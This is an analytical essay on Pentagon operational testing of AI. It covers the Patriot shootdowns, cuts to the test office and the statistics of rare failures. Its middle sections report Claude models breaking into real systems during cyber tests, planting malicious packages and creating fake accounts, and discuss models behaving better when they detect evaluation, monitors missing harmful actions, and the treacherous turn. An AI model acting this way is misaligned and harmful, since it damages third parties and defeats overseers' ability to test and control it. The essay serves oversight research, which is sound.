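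Kane and Chaudhry would let the Pentagon speed up security certification for software. Before software can run on a military network, officials must certify that it won't endanger the network's security, which can take 12 to 18 months. Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional certification the default and monitor the software while it runs. But they would still require an independent evaluation of whether it does what its vendor claims, and would keep any model out of a targeting cell until tests against analysts had shown it was accurate. They expect this testing to speed up adoption, because commanders field systems they trust.

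This plan would catch ordinary errors well, and tests for prompt injection would expose some weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The plan is less suited to detecting misalignment. Comparing the model with analysts would reveal a bias towards the wrong goal only if testers examined which errors the model made as well as how many, and none of the proposed tests is designed to detect a model that behaves well until the trial is over.

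### What operational tests have found

Operational tests regularly expose serious faults that earlier tests missed. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a survey published with the office's annual report, found that 30 of 83 tests in fiscal year 2016 revealed significant problems that were previously unknown. It counted 179 significant problems that year, which affected how well systems did their job, how reliable they were, or how well they would survive an attack.

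Those numbers are also evidence of weaknesses in earlier testing. According to the 2014 edition, DOT&E began the survey after Congress complained in 2011 that programmes were discovering problems in operational tests that they should have found and corrected in development. *Premature Weapons Testing Drains Military Budget* (2014) reports that 44 programmes showed significant problems in their operational tests in 2013. Only a dozen had problems that first surfaced there, which implies that the other 32 entered the tests with known faults. The dozen might have found their new problems sooner if they had held realistic trials earlier, as the 18th Airborne Corps did with Maven.

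Testing of the Marine Corps' Enhanced Combat Helmet revealed a fault that a Marine could have discovered in use only by being hit. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* reports that testers found the shell could bend inward far enough to present a serious risk of injury or death. The Marine Corps had resisted the test procedure that exposed the fault, which suggests that a tester from inside the programme might not have insisted on it.

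But this record provides little evidence about rare failures. A problem that shows up within a few dozen trials is probably common, and the survey counts only the problems that testers found. To estimate how many they missed, somebody would have to trace failures in combat back to earlier tests. This can be done in one case, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The United States and four allies sent about 60 Patriot fire units to the invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. The units had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, later reported that the units had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the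 nine caused damage or loss of life, and the Board judged the missile defence a substantial success.

Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* discussed the death of one of them, the Navy pilot Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriots had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

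The Defense Science Board described a complex chain of failures and often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. One was the Mode IV identification friend or foe equipment on coalition aircraft, which was supposed to show Patriot crews that the aircraft were friendly. It had performed very poorly. This was "not exactly a surprise", the Board wrote, because the same problem had appeared in many training exercises. The Board remained "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve and support" for a robust repair. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that investigators blamed this equipment in particular for the loss of the British aircraft.

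Others had given earlier warnings. According to a July 2003 Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), too few aircraft had been positively identified in exercises and tests in the region, with "too many points of failure". Philip Coyle, a former director of the test office, said that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems in telling friend from foe, and concluded that fixing them had clearly not been a priority.

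Poor communications made the danger worse. Air-defence systems could not reliably share what they detected or establish that two radar tracks belonged to the same aircraft, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Even its link to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

The Army had also set up the Patriot batteries for heavy missile attacks, when nobody has time to deliberate. They worked largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust the software. Over 30 days in Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, which the Board put at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may well be right, and it shows that a sound design helps little once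 the operational profile has changed. The Board wanted operators to have more control over what a battery did.

The Board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, enough for even very improbable failures to kill somebody. If there were two million, the two shootings amount to one per million observations, and a test with 10,000 observations would have had about a 1 per cent chance of producing one. But testers didn't need to reproduce a shooting to find one of the likely causes, because the identification equipment failed often. The best argument that a test of ordinary size can help prevent a rare disaster is that many rare accidents depend on a fault that occurs often, which testers can find long before the accident happens.

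The argument is harder to apply to misalignment. The maintenance scheduler's bias appears often enough for testers to find it, but the cyber-defence agent with a planted trigger may show no sign of trouble until somebody uses the trigger.

Kane and Chaudhry present the shootings as an example of fielding automation whose failure modes no one had mapped. The Board's findings point to a different lesson, at least about the identification equipment, which people knew was unreliable and left that way. Both tests and exercises exposed the problem, so the case supports giving somebody the power to withhold a system, or restrict what it may do, until engineers have repaired it, rather than favouring testers over users. The test office lacks that power. It can only report to the defence secretary and Congress, and the law delays full production only until the report arrives.

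### What the public record says about AI

The test office's latest report lists neither Maven nor any language model among Pentagon-wide and Army programmes. Secrecy might explain some of this. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) reported that the office had withheld details it used to publish in its annual report, then resumed publishing them after members of Congress objected. But the office has no published procedure for language models, so it may have had little to report.

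The most useful public figures on Maven come from evaluations at the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Khlaaf told PBS that an investigation from about the same time had found rates as low as 30 per cent. Engineers may have improved the software a great deal since then, but nobody outside the programme can tell, because the Pentagon has published nothing newer. The corps made its comparison while improving Maven in repeated exercises, so developers can measure a system against a human baseline while they iterate. But the score alone doesn't indicate whether Maven's errors were random or systematic.

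There is even less evidence on language models. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that American forces used them to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and that the Pentagon had adopted them faster than anyone could test them for real-world risks. The companies that build them largely set their own safety standards. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. By Khlaaf's reasoning about general benchmarks, this is weak evidence of how a model performs inside Maven. Companies will also have replaced many of the tested models since.

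The public has learned of possible failures mostly through the press. In the spring of 2026, military intelligence received a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and forces began planning to intercept it. CNN's sources traced the mistake to AI, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Those sources also said that the United States came close to attacking the ship (Campbell, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, 2026). Nothing made public suggests that the model was pursuing a goal of its own, so the false report counts as an ordinary mistake unless somebody can show that it was.

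Journalists and officials can also suspect AI when the fault lies elsewhere. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far on the bombing of the Iranian school points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error. An independent record of how often Maven was right would help investigators in such cases determine whether the software was at fault.

### A smaller test office

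Hegseth cut staff at the Pentagon's independent test office in May 2025, months before announcing the acquisition reforms. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Former officials worried about losing an independent check, as the title of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* suggests.

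GAO examined the results in June 2026. Hegseth had ordered the office to go from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and staffing recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times. The office closed two directorates, including one that had handled emerging technologies, and opened new units for cyber and space. It also lost contractor support. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes how a stoppage on one contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told the auditors that they now had to assess more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

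The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. For years before the drop, the number had stayed between 237 and 266. Part of the fall was harmless, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer needed. POGO reported that the Army's new XM7 rifle was one of the weapons that lost oversight of operational testing. The office had earlier found in its own testing that the rifle and its computerised sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

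For AI, the largest gap may be in fast-track programmes. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition lets officials skip many of the usual steps to field new equipment sooner. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight to these programmes, but by February 2026 it covered only 15 of about 110, Military Times reported. The programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate, and staff feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. GAO asked Congress to consider whether to make oversight of these programmes explicit in law.

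GAO reports a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but no confirmed case of this happening. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because the audit ended about a year after the cuts and nobody documents the faults of a weapon that hasn't been tested. Still, critics can't point to a failure that the old office would have caught. In October 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross made the more modest complaint that there was no evidence the Pentagon had assessed the risks of the cuts at all, according to *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification* (2025), from Senator Warren's office.

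The cuts also expose a weakness in the argument that the tester has no stake in the result. The test office gains nothing when a particular weapon passes, but its staff and budget depend on a secretary who wants weapons sooner. A smaller office also has to rely more on analysis from the armed services and industry, as Responsible Statecraft pointed out, and both have a stake in the result. Kane and Chaudhry's proposal to house some evaluation outside the Pentagon would help if Congress funded it directly.

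Congress has already authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI. By August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They looked for another office that could evaluate generative AI at the necessary scale and found none.

### Slow, small and soon out of date

Complaints about the test office long predate Hegseth's reforms. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the office was impeding acquisition reform by imposing unnecessary oversight and excessive reporting, and by keeping contractors out of tests in which the armed services wanted them. GAO opposed the changes the Pentagon then proposed because they addressed perceived problems rather than documented ones. When GAO later reviewed programmes since fiscal 2010, military officials told it that fewer than 10 per cent had had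 significant disputes with the office over testing. GAO studied ten of those programmes closely and found considerable effects on cost or schedule in only a few.

That is good evidence that the office did not hold up most weapons, but it is less useful for judging AI. A delay of several months hardly matters to an aircraft that will fly for 40 years. If companies replace their models every few months, a six-month test may finish after troops have stopped using the model being tested. The Pentagon's 30-day requirement for new models leaves no time for a traditional operational test.

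The test office accepts part of the criticism. Its fiscal 2025 report says that live tests can't cover every combat scenario, and the office plans to use more simulation, combine stages of testing, and collect data from the early use of unfinished products. It also wants developers to build diagnostics into software so that faults are found sooner. War on the Rocks (2025) similarly described large tests of many connected systems as complex, costly and slow, and called for smarter ways to anticipate how the systems would interact. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended revising test measures as developers learn more, and adapting safety rules that the Pentagon wrote for crewed equipment.

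Testers can partly answer the objection about speed by automating their work. Once they have built a set of withheld images or simulated attacks, they can test a new model on it in hours and see whether the model fails at anything earlier versions handled. The set will gradually lose value if developers learn what is in it, so testers must keep adding to it. Trials with human crews are harder to speed up, because soldiers need time to learn a new model's habits before anyone can tell whether they notice its mistakes.

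Automation doesn't help with dangers that nobody has imagined, such as the new Russian missile tactics that surprised Ukraine's Patriot crews. Early users will discover these dangers, and the harm will be acceptable only if they can survive the first failure and recognise it.

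## The case that some misalignment escapes both tests and early use

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, draws a distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings that also centres on whether people can survive the first failure. In a low-stakes setting, any small number of a model's decisions matter little compared with its average performance over a period much longer than engineers need to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes setting, a handful of decisions can do harm that no later improvement makes up for.

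Some alignment researchers conclude that certain kinds of misalignment could get past both operational testers and early users. They make three claims, each of which needs a stronger premise than the one before. The first is that correcting a model after the fact is enough only when the stakes are low. The second is that a model's behaviour in calm conditions may reveal nothing about its behaviour in a crisis. The third is that a capable model might behave well because it thinks it is being watched.

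### When correction afterwards is enough

Christiano gives the low-stakes case a formal definition. Suppose a model makes T decisions in sequence. Let ρ be the most harm that any single decision could do if the model behaved well from then on. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before engineers can retrain the model on the results of an earlier one. The model succeeds if its total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, stays within a constant multiple of

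ρ × k × √T

If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the permitted shortfall per decision falls to a tenth of what it was. The model still makes mistakes, but retraining keeps their combined effect small.

The limit is useful only if ρ × k, roughly the damage a model can do before retraining corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake. Fielding AI early and improving it in use mainly reduces k. That suits Ukrainian drone crews, who reprogram their equipment daily and usually risk only a cheap drone. For an agent that manages strikes, ρ could be the loss of a friendly aircraft and its crew, and more frequent updates don't reduce ρ. Commanders would have to do that by limiting what the agent may do before a person has checked it.

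Christiano also assumes that the model can't quickly corrupt its own training, and that somebody can score its decisions by what people actually care about. The second assumption fails for the hypothetical maintenance scheduler. Postponing one inspection rarely does much harm, but if squadrons reward the tool for aircraft availability, retraining will reinforce its bias. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand small pieces, none of which people understand. Mathematicians have also proved limits of this kind for convex problems, in which a learner that keeps improving can't get stuck short of the best answer. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, although Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice.

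Christiano's reasoning therefore favours early fielding for office work and much of logistics. It becomes a reason for caution only if we add the premise that a single decision can do great harm, and nobody disputes that premise for weapons.

### Good conduct in calm conditions

Early use on minor tasks can't be counted on to expose a misaligned model before anyone trusts it with major ones, because some misbehaviour appears only in a crisis, as with the cyber-defence agent's planted trigger. Such misbehaviour can arise without a planted trigger or any attempt by the model to hide it. It would be enough for the model to have learned in training to push past obstacles when a task turns out to be impossible.

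Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a planning agent will exceed its authority in a real operation. The agent then gets through a year of exercises without a fault. If an agent with this tendency would also have got through them without a fault, the commander should still put the chance at 10 per cent. If the exercises were realistic enough that half of all agents with the tendency would have shown it, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. More exercises help only if some of them contain the condition that sets off the misbehaviour, and the commander may not know what that condition is.

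### The Claude incidents of 2026

The best evidence that such conditions exist comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a piece of secret information from another machine. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environments, built by an outside partner, connected to the internet.

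Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching records of its old tests, as McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. The search came after OpenAI disclosed that one of its test agents had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and reported the three incidents on 30 July. That search missed some runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

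Diagnosing the incidents took even longer. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, in that they interpreted evidence to justify continuing and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. If Anthropic had stopped at its first diagnosis, it might have fixed the network connection without changing the models.

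In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository of Python packages. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that deliberately examine new packages, but one machine leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's live database. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they rated 79 per cent of the pieces as likely signs of a real system. The model's output during the incident had clearly stated this about 1 per cent of the time.

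Researchers then re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but still went ahead in about 45 per cent, as it had without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22 per cent of runs.

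The timing of reminders also mattered. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems Mythos 5 was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if three of its own turns had followed. A military tester who checked an agent's obedience immediately after giving it a restriction could therefore badly overestimate how often it would obey late in a long operation.

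These failures were rare overall but common under certain conditions. The three incidents from July involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic had reviewed. When Anthropic simulated a similar exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. An automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, so these percentages are not rates for everyday use. Anthropic does not know how often real users set impossible tasks or leave a model's authority unclear.

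Anthropic's audits before release missed the problem because none of them combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Once the company knew about that combination, it could produce the behaviour at will. Supporters of independent testing can fairly cite this as evidence that testers find a rare failure quickly when they know which condition to create. Alignment researchers can reply that nobody knew which condition to create until the models had already entered other people's systems.

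A separate case was discovered faster. On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, saw data leaving one of their test systems through an anonymity network. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute then reviewed 122 runs of one cyber exercise and found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which attempted 43 in total. In the worst of them, it created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

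Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, so the weakness is probably not a quirk of one training run.

### Behaving better when watched

The most worrying possibility is a model that behaves well because it expects bad behaviour to have consequences. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence*, describes this as the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its own goals once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* points out that the AI's goals need not change, since it may gain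 more by trading with others or appearing friendly while it is weak, and more by force once it is strong.

Bostrom imagines how experience in the field could mislead people about such a system. A military drone fires at civilians, investigators blame an error of judgment, and engineers build a more capable model that aims better. After enough of these fixes, people conclude that smarter systems are safer. They would be right about errors of judgment, but if a model behaves well for strategic reasons, the falling accident rate is no evidence of what it will do once those reasons are gone. Bostrom also considers an AI that malfunctions in a reassuring way so that the engineers who examine it trust its successor too much.

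This part of the argument assumes far more than the earlier parts. The model needs a goal that conflicts with its operators' wishes and lasts from one task to the next. It must recognise when acting on that goal would be dangerous to it, and reliably hold back until the danger has passed. Its developers must also be unable to discover the goal by other means. One of Bostrom's variants doesn't require early deceit. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy is helpful until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. In that variant, the risk arrives with a more capable model, and the Pentagon wants newly released models within 30 days.

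The philosopher John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), predicted that critics would attack Bostrom's forms of reasoning. One difficulty is that good behaviour can't count against Bostrom's theory, since a treacherous model would behave well too. Researchers can address this by testing the premises separately. They have made the most progress on whether models recognise tests and whether models behave differently when they do.

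UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider the question without reaching an answer, or reach one and behave no differently.

In Anthropic's audit of the same model, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a second system judged whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. The second system found this in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company doesn't report how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information,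 a buyer can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. Models were given a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one obvious trap, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Even so, if Fable 5.2 had recognised a tester's trials as tests, the tester would have seen much less cheating than an ordinary user.

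Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when they are being tested, to nearly the American level, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a laboratory called Neo Research found this ability in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

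In the Claude incidents, however, the models behaved worse when they took their surroundings for a simulation. In Anthropic's recreation of the exercise, the newer models did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. So a model that recognises a test may look either safer or more dangerous than it is. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

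Anthropic suspects that models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated. This is dangerous in military use even if the model has no hidden goal. An agent that has spent a year in exercises might treat its first real order as another exercise, and take risks it would have avoided had it known the targets were real.

### Replies from those who are less worried

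Critics of the argument can point out that Anthropic found the incidents and published them. In the four it assessed in September, the models were trying to solve the exercise they were given. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. McKerchar reads both companies' cases mainly as failures of containment, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its own. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* also suggests that the break-ins would not have happened without prompting, so it is unclear whether models escape on their own.

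These are strong replies to anyone who presents the incidents as a treacherous turn. They are weaker against the claim about context, which requires only that a model do serious harm in conditions nobody tested. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But military users may well ask a model to attack something, and ships' crews and headquarters staff can't always isolate a system that has to act on the outside world.

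One model did stop its attack when it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued. A single outcome in the field, good or bad, can therefore be luck.

Misalignment can also escape detection when a model is not deliberately hiding it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when promised that its answer would stay private, compared with 13 per cent without that promise.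 Anthropic considers this effect small, and it is far from enough to show that the model planned to deceive.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking any of this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk that misaligned actions by deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published a further risk report in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed it for METR using only the company's own account. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. METR has since gained much wider access for its investigation of the four incidents, including permission for Anthropic's staff to share confidential information.

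None of these companies or institutes describes a defence system that hid a goal from its operators. Nor has any of them shown a model keeping its own goal across tasks and waiting for a better moment to pursue it. That part of the argument still rests on reasoning about what more capable models might do. The lack of a military case is less reassuring because armed forces don't publish their failures, and because Anthropic took seven months to notice the January incident despite having full transcripts of its own tests.

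*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, identifies three opportunities to catch a misbehaving model: audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. If that continues, a clean record will be weaker evidence about the next generation of models than about this one.

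## How much use it takes to see a rare failure

Statisticians can work out how much a clean record is worth. Suppose that a model has a probability p of failing in one particular way each time somebody uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through N uses without that failure is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If p were large, a long clean record would take a great deal of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't rule out makes (1 − p)ᴺ equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

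p ≈ 3 / N

Under the rule of three, N uses without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/N. It therefore takes about 300 such uses to rule out a rate above 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

### A small test and six days of use

If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 uses, an operational test with 300 trials has only a 3 per cent chance of showing it. If the Pentagon instead fields the model and troops use it 5,000 times a day, they will reach 30,000 uses in six days. By then, there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure has occurred at least once. Few tests with human crews could approach that number of uses, and this is the strongest statistical argument for early fielding.

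Users can discover the failure only when it happens. Over 30,000 uses it will happen three times on average, unless somebody recognises the first occurrence and stops using the system. That is acceptable if the model drops a paragraph from a cable. If the failure is a strike on friendly troops, the Pentagon discovers the fault through the accident it wanted to prevent.

Six days of use can also provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials. If staff repeat 300 different tasks 100 times each in nearly the same form, and the task alone decides whether the model fails, they have tried only 300 distinct cases, the same number as the testers.

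War provides fewer trials than one might expect. Even if investigators had checked the first 13,000 strikes in Iran and never found a particular failure, they could have ruled out only a failure rate above about 1 in 4,300 strikes.

### Triggers that peacetime doesn't supply

The N in the rule of three must count only the uses in which the particular failure could occur. For the hypothetical cyber-defence agent, that number is zero until an enemy sends the planted string, so until then the agent is certain to have a clean record, whether it has been used a thousand times or a billion.

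Many conditions do occur in peacetime, but rarely. Suppose that someone is jamming the network during one use in 1,000. At 5,000 uses a day, troops use the model about 1.8 million times a year, including about 1,800 times under jamming. If they never see the failure in that year, they can conclude that it happens in fewer than about 1 in 600,000 uses overall, but only that it happens in fewer than about 1 in 600 uses under jamming. In a war with constant jamming and the same level of use, a rate of 1 in 600 would mean about eight failures a day.

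Likewise, the break-ins by Claude models were rare in Anthropic's records, but severe harm was common when the company recreated the conditions that led to them.

Testers can adjust for a change in the mix of uses if they know what the change will be, but no adjustment can make up for a kind of use that nobody has tried. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* gives a way to estimate the bound on the probability of failure that testers can claim when the mix of uses in a test differs from the mix in service.

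### A new model every 30 days

Frequent replacement, which the Pentagon's 30-day requirement encourages, keeps each model's record short. If the Pentagon replaced a model after 30 days, at 5,000 uses a day, troops would have used it 150,000 times. A perfect record would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 50,000, and a failure at that rate would occur about every ten days. Four months between models may be more realistic, and a perfect record over that time would rule out rates above about 1 in 200,000. Either way, each new model starts with no record unless engineers can show that the old model's record applies to it.

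Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask instead what a clean record implies about the next period of use. They consider an observer who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30 days without a failure, the observer should think a failure in the next 30 days is as likely as not. The observer would need 570 days without a failure to be 95 per cent sure of getting through the next 30 without one.

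An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants a program with a median time to failure of a million hours, but is willing to test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. In other kinds of engineering, a simple design or small changes from a trusted predecessor can support such a belief. A newly trained language model usually has neither.

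### Repairing faults as they appear

These calculations assume that nobody repairs the model, but the purpose of field-then-iterate acquisition is to repair it during use. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) explains how to set an upper limit on software's failure rate after a period of use and repair, without knowing how often any particular fault causes a failure.

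Start with one fault that causes failures at an average rate λ. The probability that it has not shown itself by time t is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If it has shown itself, engineers have repaired it and it causes no more trouble. The failure rate to expect from it after time t is therefore

λ × e^(−λt)

A fault with a high λ has almost certainly gone by then, and a fault with a very low λ hardly ever causes a failure, so the worst case lies in between. Differentiating with respect to λ and setting the result to zero gives λ = 1/t. Substituting that value gives a maximum of 1/(e × t). If the program began with N faults, their combined failure rate can on average be no higher than

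N / (e × t)

If a model started with 20 faults, the ceiling on its failure rate after 30 days and 150,000 uses is about one failure in 20,000 uses, or one every four days. The ceiling keeps falling for as long as troops use the model and engineers repair it, which is the mathematical case for iteration. But total use must double each time to halve the ceiling, so the next halving takes another 30 days and the one after that takes 60.

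Bishop and Bloomfield assume that somebody detects every failure and that engineers correct its cause immediately and perfectly, without changing the other faults. They also assume that no two faults can cause the same failure and that the operational profile is stable, so each fault's rate stays constant. A move from exercises to war breaks this last assumption, because a fault whose rate is near zero in peacetime can have a high rate on the first day of fighting.

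Neural networks fit the other assumptions badly. Retraining can change many behaviours at once, and a trained model has no list of separate faults from which to estimate N. The formula therefore assumes cleaner repairs than the Pentagon can expect from AI vendors, and rare failures would last a long time even with those repairs.

### When most failures go unreported

Bishop and Bloomfield also consider imperfect detection. If d failures occur on average for each one that leads to a repair, the ceiling rises to

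N × d / (e × t)

Suppose operators report only one in ten occurrences of a failure, because they miss the rest or find reporting a chore. The first report then comes, on average, at the tenth occurrence, and there is a 35 per cent chance that none of the first ten is reported. For the model with 20 faults, the ceiling after 30 days rises from one failure every four days to more than two a day.

Reporting also changes the earlier comparison with a small test. The failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has a 95 per cent chance of occurring within six days, but it takes 60 days to reach the same chance that someone will report it. On a 30-day cycle, the Pentagon would have replaced the model by then.

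A record without reported failures becomes weaker evidence in the same way. The table gives the highest failure rate consistent with such a record, at 95 per cent confidence, for a model that troops use 5,000 times a day.

| Length of record | Uses | If operators report every failure | If operators report one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 days | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
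| 4 months | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 year | 1.8 million | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 60,000 |

A month without a single report is thus compatible with a failure every day.

### The faults that repairs reach last

Adams's 1984 data on faults in IBM's software give some idea of how many faults iteration would leave behind. Littlewood and Strigini note that about a third of the faults caused errors only once in every 5,000 years of running. Fenton and Neil (1999) report in *Software metrics* that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures in operation.

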